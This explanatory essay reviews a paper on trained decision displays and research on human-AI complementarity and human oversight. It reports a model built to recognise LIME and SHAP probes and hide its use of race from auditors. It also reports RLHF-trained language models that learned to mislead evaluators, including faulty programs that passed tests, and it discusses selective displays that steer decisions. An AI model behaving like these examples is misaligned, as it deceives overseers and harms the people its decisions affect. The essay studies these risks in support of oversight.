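For butterflies and moths, people did worse with examples chosen using the ordinary classifier's representation than with random ones. As in the scatterplot task, a representation that suited the machine did not suit people. Even with the better examples, the participants, who had no medical training and no side information, did worse than the classifier.

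Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to train only for correct decisions. Accuracy rose to 97.8% and 90.0% when they showed people the closest example from the class the network predicted and the most distant example from the other class. They advise against choosing examples this way in practice because it pushes people towards the machine's answer, whether right or wrong, but M∘M's objective would reward this choice.

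A person working with a machine usually performs at a level between the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination fell well short of the AI when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but beat both when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

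Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the findings agree with those of the 2024 analysis, which shares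 almost no studies with this one. M∘M's loan experiment also fits the pattern. Workers who were shown a face did better than workers who weren't, but not better than the model.

Results vary a lot around these averages, and some designs do beat both the person alone and the machine alone. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire one tile at a time. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and players could choose only among those with scores close to the best. When the range of allowed scores was set to the value that worked best, players did about 30% better than people who chose freely and 2.3% better than the agent alone.

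Part of this result is guaranteed. The narrowest setting reproduces the agent's choice and the widest reproduces the person's, so the best setting must do at least as well as either on average. The researchers also tried dozens of settings, and picking the best of many tends to exaggerate its lead, although several settings beat the agent. They acknowledge that results from one toy game may not generalise. The method achieves its gain by taking options away from people, whereas M∘M leaves every option open.

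*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a larger gain in a stock-ordering task in which people made the final decision. People working with a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person alone and the language model alone, a gain of about 10%. Standard optimisation software gave recommendations in every condition, so people working without the language model also had some help.

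Neither experiment tested the situation in the emergency room, where the machine should supply what the person lacks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show in theory that people can be sure of gaining from an AI if its errors tend to run opposite to their own. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers evidence from people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AIs predicted about equally well, but the one that added more to what people already knew helped them more. With that AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with a standard one, and 6.94 with one that also showed what the AI was adding to their own information.

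## What the paper offers to human oversight

A person oversees a machine system if they can understand, question and overrule what it does. How well they can do this depends partly on their role. Hilgard describes the auditor, who reviews finished predictions; the fallback, who decides only the cases a machine hands over; and the collaborator, whose decisions feed back into the machine's training. M∘M makes people collaborators, and the argument for this begins with how badly people perform as auditors.

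### People as auditors

To keep a machine's good predictions and correct the bad ones, an auditor has to tell them apart, and the studies Hilgard collects suggest that people often can't. They follow good advice less often than they should, which researchers attribute to intolerance of a machine's errors, a wish to stay in control and, among experts, overconfidence.

People also accept bad advice, especially when it comes with an explanation. Hilgard and colleagues cite Lai and Tan (2019), who found that even nonsensical explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation. Simpler models don't necessarily help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people who could follow a model step by step were worse at finding and correcting its errors than people who couldn't see inside it.

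An explanation can also hide what a model does. LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, feed a model altered copies of a case. These copies look unlike real data, so Hilgard was able to build a model that recognised them. It used race to predict whether real defendants would reoffend, but switched to a harmless feature whenever it received an altered copy. As a result, race was the top feature in none of LIME's explanations and fewer than half of SHAP's. An auditor relying on either tool could have approved a model that discriminated by race.

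Hilgard also cites research in which judges used risk scores to justify harsh punishments for some groups but overruled unfavourable scores for others. Letting people overrule a machine can therefore add to unfairness as well as correct it.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes. In the experiment, 416 people answered 3,957 questions with known answers, many of them about AI behaviour, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. Some people had help from Anthropic's Sonnet, which offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. Others had help from Google's Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

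| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet wrong), 36.2% (Gemini wrong) |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% (Sonnet wrong) |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% (Gemini wrong) |

People with help were about as accurate overall as people without it, because they agreed more often when the AI was right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. That is a bad tradeoff for oversight. On detailed unsafe plans, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

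People saw Sonnet's candidates in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred, but this did not stop them from choosing its preferred answer. In the lie-detection task, when that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

### The case for a display without a verdict

Hilgard and colleagues object to the fallback role partly for practical reasons. In many fields, people are unlikely to let a machine make final decisions without human approval, particularly when they know its data are incomplete. M∘M leaves every decision to a person. Hilgard and colleagues argue that keeping people in control also matters for performance, because people who feel they have lost control are reluctant to adopt predictions and sometimes go against them.

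A person who makes the decision can also apply standards that the training objective omits, such as fairness, and use information the model lacks. Hilgard gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the records, patients with asthma died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which the model could not learn from the data.

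M∘M would not necessarily solve this problem, because it scores decisions against the same records. A doctor who rated an asthma patient as high-risk would usually be scored as wrong, since most of these patients survived. Training would favour displays that made doctors less likely to give that rating. People can bring outside criteria to an M∘M display, but training discourages their use when they conflict with the recorded outcomes.

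The remaining argument is that a display fitted to human judgment helps people think about the case, whereas a prediction gives them something to agree or disagree with. The best support comes from a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini with 87.7% accuracy. The researchers kept the AI's verdicts where it was confident and gave people the other 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people without help were right 71.3% of the time. This division of labour raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

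Jain and colleagues then compared ten forms of AI help. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only its search results and selected evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This supports showing people material to judge instead of a conclusion, although the researchers designed the display by hand rather than training it on people's decisions.

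As people became better at fact-checking, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A display trained on beginners may therefore stop suiting them as they gain experience. M∘M could in principle collect new answers and retrain, but its theory assumes that the way people respond doesn't change.

### What the experiments did not measure

Hilgard and colleagues did not test whether people notice a machine's errors or overrule it at the right times. For the loan experiment, they report only overall accuracy, which can hide large differences in how often people correct the machine. Suppose a machine is right about 73% of loans. One group of workers gets 90% of those loans right and corrects 12% of the machine's errors. Another gets 75% right and corrects 53% of the errors. Both groups are about 69% accurate overall. The paper's figures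 don't show which group its participants resembled.

One of the paper's results offers a hint that people may rely on the faces even when they would do better to ignore them. When the faces were still untrained, enough workers relied on them to bring accuracy below that of workers who saw no face. Loan officers might be more sceptical than these crowd workers.

It is also unclear what overruling would mean in M∘M. A loan officer who sees "80% likely to repay" can compare that figure with the application and reject it, but a face or a plot contains no such prediction to reject. If the machine gets a case wrong, the error lies in what the display emphasises or leaves out, and someone who sees only the display can't check for omissions. The loan workers saw the application's main figures beside the face, so they could notice high debt even though the face carried almost no information about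 it. The students in the scatterplot task saw only the plot.

The phrase "human in the loop" adds to the confusion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and commentators use it to make AI systems sound safe without saying what the person does. They accept that "loop" fairly describes training in which people's feedback improves a machine, but point out that such "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight".

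Hilgard and colleagues describe M∘M as a "human-in-the-loop" training procedure, but the people in that loop only supply examples of how people respond and don't check the system. Any claim that M∘M provides oversight therefore has to rest on the person who uses the finished display, and the experiments didn't test oversight by that person.

### Steering the person who decides

M∘M uses a surrogate, ĥ, to predict how people will respond to a display, and trains the display to make their responses match the correct outcomes. Someone who wanted different responses could replace the correct outcomes with their own target. A broker who earned a fee on every loan could set the target to "approve" for every application and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

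Hilgard and colleagues compare this danger to that of persuasive technology, meaning systems designed to change what people think or do, and recommend following the ethical guidelines that researchers in that field have developed. They ask that a system's goals match the user's and that people know what they are revealing about how they think. Hilgard adds that a system meant to correct people's biases must first learn what those biases are, and that this information could harm them if someone mishandled it.

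Nir Rosenfeld, one of the paper's authors, later studied in *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) what happens when the system's goals conflict with the user's. In its model, a system describes items to a user by showing only some of their features. Everything it shows must be true, but it chooses what to show so that the user says yes as often as possible. It also knows how the user makes choices, which is the kind of knowledge a surrogate provides.

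The paper's simplest example can be illustrated with hotels. A hotel with a sea view is worth booking unless there is a building site next door. Of all hotels, 98% have both the view and the building site, 1% have only the view, and 1% have only the building site. A booking site that can show only one fact per hotel shows the view whenever there is one. Guests who take the description at face value book 99% of the hotels and make the right decision about only 2% of all hotels. If they ignored the descriptions and never booked, they would be right about 99%.

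Users can defend themselves against a system's selective descriptions by learning from earlier choices. Nair and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a decision rule that accounts for this selectivity, as long as some rule of the kind it considers fits the user's past experience perfectly. They conclude that even a little learning can help a great deal. But the user has to know how earlier choices turned out. Hotel guests find out when they arrive, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

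A system can also steer people for a purpose that most of them might support. *Decongestion by Representation* (Nahum, Noti and colleagues, including Rosenfeld and Parkes, 2023) considers holiday rentals. If many guests choose the same house, one gets it and the others get nothing. The method learns which features to show by default so that guests spread out. Its objective is the total price of the properties people choose minus a penalty for each surplus guest, and it predicts their choices with a model trained on past ones. In tests with 12-feature items and simulated users whose preferences were based on real film ratings, the learned displays produced nearly as much total benefit as the best possible ones.

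In this model, every feature adds value, so hiding one can make a property look worse than it is but never better. Guests are therefore safe from the trap in the hotel example. They may still miss a house they would have preferred, because the system serves guests as a group. Nahum and colleagues warn that the system could discriminate if it kept diverting the same people from their first choices, and that a platform could use the method against its users' interests.

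The same risk arises in oversight whenever the company that supplies a system also designs the display that others use to check it. A company that wants approvals has the same incentive as the booking site, and can act on that incentive without stating anything false.

### Correct decisions and human approval

M∘M has an important safeguard against this kind of steering because it rewards a display only when the person's decision matches the recorded outcome. Much language model training has lacked that check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. The second model stands in for human judgment, much as ĥ does in M∘M, but RLHF rewards a favourable judgment whether or not it is correct.

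Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed what can go wrong in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the programs, they simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program.

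Training made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct. When the researchers trained the question-answering model on general chatbot ratings, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and acceptance of wrong ones rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs also became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but any training that rewards approval still creates an incentive to make answers convincing whether or not they are correct.

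Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness. The answers became more accurate, and people accepted wrong ones much less often than after training on approval. But this training doesn't reward a model for helping people judge whether an answer is right, and in the question-answering task the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left people unsure.

Applied to this task, M∘M's objective would train a model to present each answer so that people accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. A good presentation of a faulty program would make the fault easy to find. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Hilgard and colleagues tried this, but it is probably the most useful idea the paper offers to people who oversee AI.

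Training machines this way requires somebody to already know the right answers. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty collections of test questions and kept eight. Common reasons for rejecting the others included that models already answered nearly everything correctly and that the reference answers relied on unchecked AI judges. Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from especially careful human raters, which works only as long as such people can find the truth. As AI systems take on work that experts can't reliably check, the cases where oversight matters most will have no recorded answers to train on.

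One could train a display on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. It is an open question whether the display would still lead people to good decisions on those problems. A surrogate is reliable only for displays similar to those people have already judged, and a more capable system might make mistakes unlike any in the training set.

### The legal duty and a lender's display

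Wilson and colleagues note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires effective human oversight, and that Britain's data protection regulator says human input must be "meaningful". They add that the legal meaning of the Act's requirement is not yet clear, and suggest looking at what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes a difference.

Suppose a lender adopted the display from the loan experiment, which shows a face generated by a trained model beside the application's main figures. A loan officer could intervene in every case, because no loan would go through without a human decision. The officer could check the figures but could not see why the face looked trustworthy or worried, and would struggle to explain a refusal that depended on it. Whether intervention made a difference would depend on how often officers went against what the face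 seemed to recommend, and whether they were right to do so. The lender would have to measure both, because the paper provides no evidence on either.

M∘M could even weaken an applicant's position. According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions "based 'solely on automated processing'". A lender could argue that its decisions fall outside this rule because an officer makes each one, even if the officers nearly always do what the face suggests.
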